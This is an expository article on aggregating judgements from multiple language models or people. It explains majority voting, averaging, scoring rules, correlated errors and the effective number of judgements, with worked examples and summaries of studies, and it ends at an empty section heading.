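# Combining many judgements into one machine answer: votes, crowds, debate, markets and stakes

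## What it takes to turn many judgements into one answer

Aggregation means using a rule to turn several judgements about a question into one. A judgement here is one participant's answer, or one participant's probability that something will happen, and the participant may be a person or an AI model. The practice is old. Juries vote, committees argue and then vote, and bookmakers' odds move with the money that bettors put down. Engineers now apply the same rules to language models by putting a question to several models, or to one model several times, and combining the replies. Such a group of models or samples is called an ensemble. In each case, people hope that the members' mistakes will cancel. How far they do depends on how the members' mistakes are related and on what each member has a reason to report.

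### One question, ten models

In an invented case, someone asks ten models in November whether a regulator will approve a certain drug before the end of the year. Six lean towards yes, three at 55% and three at 60%. The other four rate approval very unlikely, two at 5% and two at 10%.

A majority vote counts each model's preferred answer and ignores how strongly the model prefers it. Here yes wins by six to four.

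Averaging keeps the strength of each judgement. The mean of the ten probabilities is 37.5%, which makes no the likelier answer. (The median, the middle of the ranked list, is 55%, so even someone who has settled on "take the centre" still has a choice to make.)

In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge, human or machine, decides between them. The result depends on which argument holds up against the opponent's reply, not on how many models are on each side. Suppose the model arguing for no produces the regulator's calendar, which puts the deciding meeting in January. The judge answers no and is close to certain. Many papers also use "debate" for a process in which several models read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote, which is better called "discussion". In this example, a discussion might spread the news about the calendar, or the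 four doubters might give in under pressure.

In a prediction market, participants trade a contract that pays $1 if the regulator approves the drug and nothing otherwise, and observers read the price as a probability. Traders with more money can push the price further, so if the four doubters had built up large balances on earlier questions, the price might settle at 20 cents. Related methods leave out the trading and weight each judgement by how much its owner has staked on it.

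So the same ten models give yes, 37.5%, a firm no, or 20%, depending on the rule. The regulator's decision will not show which rule was best, because an event with a probability of 37.5% happens fairly often. Comparing the rules requires many questions and a way to score the answers.

### An ox and a jury

The best-known early data set on crowd judgement also shows that the answer depends on the rule used to combine the guesses. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of a fat ox after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. He took the median of the 787 legible cards, reasoning that a majority of entrants would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The published median was 1,207 lb, and the true weight was 1,198 lb.

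Both numbers were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked the worksheets and found a median of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. The mean of the cards was also 1,197 lb. The mean was lower than the median because the low guesses were further from the middle than the high ones. Both averages were more accurate than most individual guesses. A quarter of the entrants guessed 1,162 lb or less and another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more, so at least half missed by 35 lb or more. The mean's exact match was partly luck, and one contest cannot show that means are generally more accurate than medians.

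Why should a crowd beat its typical member at all? For votes, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical answer in 1785. In the form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem needs the following conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of them correct whatever the group does, and the majority decides.
- Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
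- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other voter is right.

Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever six or more of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.753$$

If 11 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure rises to about 98%. This gain comes entirely from voters making their mistakes on different occasions, which is why the calculation requires independence. Adding voters makes the result worse when each is wrong more often than right. If 11 independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 25% of the time.

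### Two meanings of independence

People who call a group's judgements independent may mean that the participants did not see each other's answers, which can be called isolation. Or they may mean that the participants' errors are statistically unrelated given the right answer, so that knowing one participant was wrong doesn't help you predict whether another was. Aggregation needs unrelated errors, but an organiser can only arrange isolation.

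The clause about fixing the truth is needed because judges can agree simply by being right. Two good thermometers agree all day because both follow the temperature. Their agreement is a problem only when both give the same wrong reading.

Voters who never confer can still make related errors, because they may have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to infer from voters' isolation that their errors are unrelated. Galton's entrants were uninfluenced by oratory, as *Vox Populi* puts it, but they were all looking at the same ox, and an unusually thick coat would have misled butchers and farmers alike.

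The point is clearer with AI models, because a model can be copied. Suppose a model has learned a false date from its training data. If ten copies run on separate machines, with no way to communicate, and each is asked for the date, all ten will give the same wrong answer. Similarly, if 11 copies of a model that is right on 60% of two-way questions always answer alike, their majority is also right on 60%. They gain none of the 15 percentage points that Condorcet's voters gained.

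Real copies differ a little because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much this helps by drawing eight answers to each problem from each of several open models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74% to 77% of the time when the Qwen3 models reasoned step by step, and 61% to 65% of the time when they did not. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form and wrong ones should seldom match by chance, two wrong answers still matched about half the time with reasoning on.

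In the extreme case, the copies never disagree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong default answer whose meaning the model repeats in all 15 random samples. A vote over those samples is unanimous, so anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability will trust the wrong answer most.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, uses pairs of document sets built around the same question. A model that got the first version wrong was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as a model that got the first right. If the errors were unrelated, the ratio would be 1. The paper attributes the result to stable false beliefs, which may be too strong a conclusion from the ratio alone, since differences in difficulty between questions would also raise it above 1. Under either explanation, asking again is about equally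 unhelpful for cancelling errors.

Replacing copies of one model with different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both erred on a four-option test question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

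Isolation is still useful because it stops one participant's mistake from spreading to the others, as can happen when people or models read each other's work. But it leaves every other shared cause of error in place.

### Scoring a probability

A vote doesn't record how confident the voter is, so much of the work on aggregation uses probability forecasts instead. Each participant gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that an event will happen. The problem is then how to score that number so that participants report what they believe.

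Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up this problem for the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters who knew how their office would mark them could end up "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier's remedy was to penalise the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Write *r* for the reported probability, and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

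$$(r-y)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (The 1950 version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.) The log score is the other common choice. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better.

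Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true belief. One calculation shows why for the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and is wondering what to report. The expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-r)^2+0.3r^2=(r-0.7)^2+0.21$$

The 0.21 is unavoidable because the weather is uncertain. The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero only when *r* = 0.7. Because only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, the rule is strictly proper.

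Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property, including the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. The table gives the same forecaster's expected penalty under each rule.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

If forecasters are scored by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 100%. The forecasts would then all look certain, and averaging them could not recover the doubt each person had left out.

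The Brier and log scores differ sharply when a forecaster is confident and wrong. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen loses just under 1 point by the Brier score and 6.9 by the log score, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite. The choice between the two scores can change which forecaster ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also warn that the literature uses two sign conventions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, for example, treat higher scores as better.

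A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the expected score. If a single prize goes to the best score among a hundred entrants, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% may do better to report 95%, because that sets the forecast apart from the field and gives it a better chance of winning if it rains. Propriety also doesn't make errors independent, so ten copies of a model can each report exactly what they "believe" and all be wrong together.

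### Three meanings of incentive

A mechanism is called incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. For Galton's entrants, "best" meant ordinary gain. The sixpence entry fee was enough to keep practical jokers away, and the hope of a prize gave people a reason to look hard at the ox. When a company enters its model in a forecasting contest, this kind of gain, in money or reputation, goes to the company and not to the model, which has no money of its own.

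What a model does have is a training history, and that history fixed what the model learned to maximise. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observe, this pays a lucky guess as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Their alternative subtracts a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model says so honestly, the expected reward works out at

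$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which grows with *p*, so the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The log score would spoil this. An answer that is certainly wrong, offered with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an honest coin-flip would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model would learn to be reliably wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each reward on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the Brier term. The Brier term reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of question, it reduced the gap only from 0.46 to 0.21, so the improvement carried over in part.

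"Incentive" can also mean what a rule would reward, whether or not anyone responds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. In one of their experiments, a program had to predict two random quantities, and a deliberately bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the better-scoring learners over the worse ones, the programs often did, although the way they were scored had not changed.

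The distinction matters whenever someone applies a scoring rule to a finished model. Suppose an operator asks a model with fixed weights for a probability and records its Brier score. The incentive to be honest exists, since the algebra above holds for any source of numbers, but the score doesn't change or reward the model. If the model's forecasts are honest, that is because of its earlier training or the wording of the prompt. The operator can still use the score to choose which models to keep, or how much weight to give each one.

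## Why shared errors limit what a group can add

Even if every member of a group reports honestly, combining their answers may gain little, because the members may be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. When the group takes an average, a short calculation shows how much these shared errors limit the improvement.

### The effective number of judgements

Suppose *N* participants each estimate a quantity on many questions. Each participant's errors average out to zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two participants have correlation *r*. The error of the group's average is the sum of the *N* errors divided by *N*. Its variance therefore collects σ² once for each participant and *r*σ² once for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, all divided by *N*²:

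$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/*N*. So the correlated group does exactly as well as an independent group of this size:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

This is the effective number of judgements. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble each other. As *N* grows, the effective number rises towards 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

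| Error correlation | 5 judgements | 10 judgements | 100 judgements | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When the correlation between their errors is 0.7, ten judgements average out as much error as 1.4 independent ones, and adding ninety more raises that figure by only about 0.05. Five judgements with a correlation of 0.2 average out more error than any number of judgements with a correlation of 0.7.

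In a real group, some pairs of members are more correlated than others. The formula is still exact if *r* is the mean correlation over all pairs, as long as the members have equal variances and equal weights.

### A bias that everyone shares

The calculation so far concerns variance, the scatter of errors around their own mean. If the mean error is some bias *b* instead of zero, the expected squared error of the average is

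$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

and adding members shrinks only the second term. Imagine forecasters whose probabilities run 10 percentage points too high on average, with independent scatter of 15 points around that. One forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error is 18 points. The average of a hundred such forecasters still misses by 10.1 points, although their effective number is a full hundred.

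Bias can also change from question to question, with everyone too high on one and too low on the next. These shared errors average out across many questions, so they show up as error correlation and leave *b* at zero. But adding members does not remove them from any single question.

Language models have a lot of this question-by-question bias. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) sampled open models up to 30 times on rough-estimate problems from physics, geography and demographics, where an answer within a factor of ten is respectable. About 87% of the squared error, measured in powers of ten, came from bias that a model's samples shared on a given problem. Averaging 30 answers cut the mean miss only from 1.84 to 1.71 powers of ten. At least one of the 30 answers was within a factor of ten of the reference value on 57% of problems,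 but the average was that close on only 33%, compared with 32% for a single answer.

Some of the reference values in that problem set are implausible, and a wrong reference value looks exactly like a bias that every model shares. Different models did share less bias, and a team of five similar-sized models did better on these problems than any of its members.

### Error of the average, average error, and diversity

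Another identity holds on every single question and assumes nothing about independence or bias. Write the forecasts as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, their mean as *x̄* and the outcome as *y*. Then

$$(\bar x-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-y)^2-\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. Each member's error is the gap between its forecast and the mean plus the gap between the mean and the outcome. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because the gaps from the mean sum to zero, leaving only the two squared terms. Krogh and Vedelsby applied this result to neural networks in 1994.

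Suppose two forecasts give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean is 0.7, and each forecast is 0.1 away from it, so the diversity is 0.01. The mean forecast scores 0.09, which is 0.10 − 0.01.

Diversity is never negative, so an averaged forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average. It can still score worse than its best member, as it did here, where the forecaster who said 0.8 scored 0.04.

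More spread doesn't automatically help either. If the two forecasts move apart to 0.5 and 0.9, diversity rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the average error also rises, from 0.10 to 0.13, so the mean forecast still scores 0.09. Added diversity helps when the average individual error rises by less than the diversity does. If members are unbiased and equally accurate, the expected diversity is σ²(1 − *r*)(1 − 1/*N*), and subtracting that from σ² gives the variance formula above. Low correlation and high diversity are therefore the same thing when accuracy is fixed.

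An organiser can compute diversity before anyone knows the outcome, *y*, because the formula does not include *y*. For the same reason, the organiser cannot use diversity to detect a bias that all the members share. Ten forecasts of 0.70 have zero diversity whether the true chance is 0.70 or 0.20.

### Condorcet's theorem with correlated voters

Votes need separate treatment because a small change in how many voters are right can leave the result unchanged or reverse it. In the previous section, 11 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time produced a majority that was right 75% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall if half the questions give every voter a 90% chance of being right and the other half give every voter a 30% chance. On any one question, the voters are still independent.

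The majority of 11 is now right almost always on the easy half and about 8% of the time on the hard half, or 54% overall. That is worse than one voter. A very large electorate would be right on exactly half the questions. The error correlation follows from a formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič give for this case, the variance of the chance of being right divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result:

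$$r=\frac{0.3^2}{0.6\times0.4}=0.375$$

By the effective-number formula, this jury of 11 is equivalent to 2.3 independent voters, but that does not mean its majority vote is more accurate than a single voter. The formula correctly gives the variance of the *share* of voters who are right, but it does not predict whether that share will be above or below one half.

"Jury Theorems", Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a basic tension between the theorem's two premises, independence and competence. The example has the same tension, because the voters are independent only once the question is fixed, and they may well then be wrong more often than right.

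Kaniovski (2008) proved that, for one family of voting patterns, positive correlation makes a jury less reliable, and that adding members to such a jury can reduce its reliability up to a certain size and increase it beyond that. Shared sources of information set a stricter limit. The literature review that opens *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) includes a result by Dietrich and List showing that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even an enormous electorate is no more reliable than those sources.

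Pivato's theorem shows that large groups still reach the truth if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows, along with some milder conditions. This fits with the effective number, whose ceiling of 1/*r* rises as *r* falls. Citizens of a large, thinly connected society might meet the correlation condition, since most pairs of them have little in common.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fitted a version of the effective-number formula that allows correlation to decline as a team of models grows. Among the teams they tested, only those that mixed different models escaped a fixed ceiling. Results from teams of five or fewer were enough to predict the ceiling for teams of 30.

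### Hard questions and false beliefs

Two different situations can produce the same error correlation. Suppose 100 models answer a question with many possible answers, and 30 get it right.

Suppose 100 models answer a question and 30 get it right. If the question is just hard, the other 70 may make unrelated mistakes. If their votes are spread over ten wrong answers, each gets about seven, and the right answer wins with 30. But if the 70 share an error that leads them all to the same wrong answer, the right answer loses 70 to 30. A table that records only which models were right would be identical in both cases.

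In general, a plurality vote (most votes wins) among many samples settles on the answer the samples give most often. Difficulty alone doesn't make the vote wrong as long as the wrong answers scatter, but a shared false belief does once it gets more votes than the correct answer. Scattering requires several possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so difficulty alone can make the vote wrong, just as a shared false belief can.

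Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, builds a model with a separate number for each cause. Each problem has a difficulty, which makes errors correlated. When a model errs, it lands with probability *s* on one particular wrong answer that attracts the others too, and otherwise on a wrong answer of its own. The chance that all *M* models agree on the same wrong answer is then

$$s^M\times \Pr(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

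Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 10% of problems. If *s* is 0.5, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of problems, and if *s* is 0.9, they do so on 6.6%. No rule based only on agreement can detect those cases.

Liu measured that rate for a panel of four models from different developers. It was 0.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3.0% on GPQA, a set of science questions. The shared mistakes on GPQA came from habits all four models had, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question needed another.

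The data only partly fit Liu's conclusion that models' errors are mostly their own in mathematics and partly shared in science. The rate on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA, a science test. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with up to ten options per question, it was 14.3%. Liu attributes this to the multiple-choice format, which forces models into the same wrong answers. But MMLU-Pro questions have up to nine wrong options and GPQA questions have three, so the format should produce fewer matching errors on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA.

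The panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was also oddly low, at 45.8%. One of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% alone on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Liu's prompts, output limits or grading may have lowered the panel's score. The algebra that separates the two causes is sound, but the measured rates may not apply to models running normally.

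When models share a false belief, the reasoning behind their answers may still contain useful information that a vote count discards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call this "confabulation consensus" and attribute it to shared training data, similar preference training and common prompts. They looked at school mathematics problems on which the majority was wrong and a minority right, so majority voting failed on all of them by definition. A model that compared the arguments at the point where they diverged picked the right answer in 65% of those cases.

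### How often erring models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured most directly how often models share false beliefs. As the previous section reported, when two models both erred on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This result comes from 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. A second collection, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models both erred, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Every pair of models agreed at above the random rate.

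They then ran a regression to see which pairs agree most. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers agreed on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 74%. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 5. In both collections, choosing the best model from each of several developers gives a group whose errors coincide more than those of weaker models would.

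Better models agree more when they are wrong, perhaps because they have converged on the same false beliefs. But the questions that good models still get wrong are an unusual set, and some will have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly counts as making the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to correct than others. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and the gap above it overstates how much the models have in common beyond the effect of the questions themselves.

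### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority of those people set the right answer. The mean error correlation between two models was 0.391, so the nine were worth

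$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

independent votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6 for any number of similar models. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two further data sets of the same general kind, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

To see how much of this came from difficulty, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. Kohli then simulated a panel in which each model kept its own error rate within each group but erred independently of the others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real one. Shared difficulty explained about 7% of that gap, or 13.5% when the items were sorted into ten groups.

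This test uses human disagreement to measure difficulty, so its evidence for shared false beliefs is weaker than it looks. A sentence pair that people find easy may be hard for every language model, and the test would count the resulting errors as unexplained by difficulty.

In Kohli's counts, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of those, so on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong label. If each model had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched about once in 256 times. A shared bias must account for most of those 29, and Kohli found one towards the label "contradiction". On sentence pairs that people read differently, this bias may be more like a different convention for using the labels than a false belief about the world.

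People did better on the same measure. Ten simulated labellers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the data set. The simulation drew each person's label independently from the item's recorded mix of labels. This left out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, so these figures are probably too high.

A panel with an effective number near two can still outperform its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling data for e-commerce, ran 21 judge configurations and measured a mean error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every member. The correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the correlations within and across families differed only slightly, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

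### Splitting shared error into two parts

Correlation says how far errors go together, and it leaves out how many errors there are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put the two in one formula. They showed models true and false claims and counted a false agreement whenever two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with error correlation *r*, the rate of false agreement is

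$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, the terms are 4.0% and 5.8%, or 9.8% in total. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

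Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five data sets, using both the models' stated answers and probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. After the researchers equalised how often each method labelled claims true, false agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims with stated answers and 9.1% with probes. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first term, because the probes made fewer errors. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the stated answers.

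With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so model family is a poor guide to which pairs will catch each other's mistakes.

### What each measure can and cannot show

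An invented comparison makes the differences between these measures plain. Two pairs of models answer 100 four-option questions.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, each model | 40 | 5 |
| Questions both get wrong | 25 | 3 |
| Same wrong answer | 15 | 3 |
| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Same answer when both wrong | 60% | 100% |

Someone who trusts a pair whenever its members agree will accept 15 wrong answers from pair A and three from pair B. Yet pair B looks worse on error correlation, which Kohli used, and on agreement when both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues used. Since better models tend to have more closely matched errors, correlation can rise from one generation of models to the next even as the number of shared mistakes falls.

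Error correlation is the right measure for calculating the variance of an average. But it does not account for which wrong answer each model gave, so it cannot distinguish errors caused by hard questions from errors caused by shared false beliefs. The rate at which models agree when both are wrong includes that information, so it helps show whether a vote can still produce the right answer, but it leaves out how often both are wrong. The false-agreement rate measures how many mistakes one model would miss in another. When claims are either true or false, however, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so this rate cannot distinguish the two causes either.

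All three describe pairs, and pairs do not determine what happens in a larger group. If three models are each wrong half the time and every pairwise correlation is zero, their majority can still be right 75% of the time or only 25%. It is right 75% of the time if all three err together on a quarter of the questions and exactly one errs on each of the rest. It is right 25% of the time if none of them errs on a quarter of the questions and exactly two err on each of the rest.

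In Chen's study, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but it was larger for larger groups. The format of the questions also mattered. On 79 science questions from GPQA, there were ten that every model got wrong in free-response form and none in multiple-choice form, probably because some model in a large pool will guess right among four options. The rate of joint failure limits what any vote can achieve, because a vote can't return an answer that no model gave. But the rate doesn't distinguish between models giving different wrong answers and all giving the same wrong answer.

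All these measurements need an answer key, which is missing in the situations where people most want to rely on agreement. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way round this. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the false-agreement rate. For the models' stated answers, this minimum accounted for between 30% and 78% of the true rate, depending on the data set. The method mostly missed cases in which at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because that model did not contradict itself.

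## Voting and weighting over answers from several models

Shared errors limit every rule for combining answers, but some rules also leave out useful information. A majority vote uses only the answers. Other rules use each model's stated confidence or its record on earlier questions, and a router chooses which model to ask based on the question. Under all these rules, the models answer without seeing each other's work, unlike in a discussion.

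### Many samples from one model

Voting became common practice with language models in a form that uses a single model. Wang and colleagues established this method, called self-consistency, in 2023. An operator asks a model the same question many times, lets it reason to a final answer each time, and returns the most common answer. This needs no training and no answer key, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the operator returns that mistake.

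In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each of 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. They split the samples into 16 groups of eight and gave each group one vote, for its most common answer. The best single group was right on 35.8% of questions, and a majority vote among the groups was right on 40.7%. At least one group was right on 44.7%.

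Their own rule tries to recover some of the difference by letting groups delegate. A group keeps part of its vote for its own answer, and keeps more when its eight samples agree. It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own, and those groups do the same, until every vote has settled on an answer. Suppose *k* groups back the leading answer and *m* back its rival, with *n* groups in all. For each side, let *r* be the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept, and let λ be the share of passed-on votes that cross to the other side. In a simplified model where all the groups on a side behave alike, the rival wins when

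$$n\,(r_{\text{lead}}\lambda_{\text{lead}}-r_{\text{rival}}\lambda_{\text{rival}})>k-m$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reasoned in unrelated ways, and they passed more than half of their delegated votes to the six. Delegation shifted the margin by 5.4, more than the wrong answer's lead of four, so the right answer won.

Over the whole test, delegation corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 correct ones, which raised accuracy to 42.2%. Delegation lowers accuracy when a model is consistently wrong, because groups that agree on a wrong answer keep more of their votes.

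### Different models, one vote each

Different models make less similar mistakes than samples from one model do, but they also differ in ability, which a majority vote ignores. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) put 1,560 questions to nine small models. The majority vote was right on 63.0% of them, and the best single model on 75.0%.

Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 stronger models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a mix of easier tests. Voting did better when the members were about equally accurate. In that case, three different models beat three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but the gain in a similar comparison on MATH-500 was too small to distinguish from chance.

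Why weaker members do so much harm is clearest with two models. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, divides the questions on which only one model is right into possible rescues, where only the weaker model is right, and possible damage, where only the stronger one is. Suppose the stronger model is right on 90% of questions and the weaker on 80%, and only the weaker is right on 4%. Then only the stronger must be right on 14%, because the difference between the two shares always equals the gap in accuracy. Adding the weaker model helps only if the vote converts possible rescues at more than 14/4, or 3.5, times the rate at which it converts possible damage. (This ignores the few questions where pooling changes an answer that both models got right or both got wrong.)

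Ali tested pairs drawn from ten open models. The correlation between two models' results explained at most 9% of the variation in how much pairing them helped. Once Ali adjusted the correlation for the models' accuracies, it explained 67% on one large science test. So a low error correlation is a poor reason to add a model unless that model is also accurate.

### The Colombian law result

The 15-model vote on Colombian law, mentioned earlier, shows how often a vote can miss a correct answer that at least one model gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, includes 305 multiple-choice items with four options each. At least one model was right on 300 of them (98.4%), while the vote was right on 257 (84.3%) and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 276 (90.5%).

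The researchers conclude that no unsupervised rule, one that works without known answers, recovers the difference. They tried only majority voting, but there is good reason to expect other rules to fall well short too. When models got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If eleven models choose B and four choose C, the split doesn't show which group is right.

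A better rule could have used the models' answers across all 305 items to give some models more weight, and might have come close to the best model's 90.5%. To reach 98.4%, it would also have had to overrule that model on exactly the right items. On 22 items, only one to three of the 15 models were right. A rule that always followed such small minorities would get many easy items wrong, because two or three models had made mistakes on them.

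The 98.4% also exaggerates what the group knew. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right one on

$$1-0.75^{15}\approx 98.7\%$$

of items. These models were far better than random, and their errors were far from independent, but some of their lone correct answers were probably luck. Several of the hardest items depended on a document that the models had not been given, or on a court ruling later than their training data.

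### A ceiling set by joint failure

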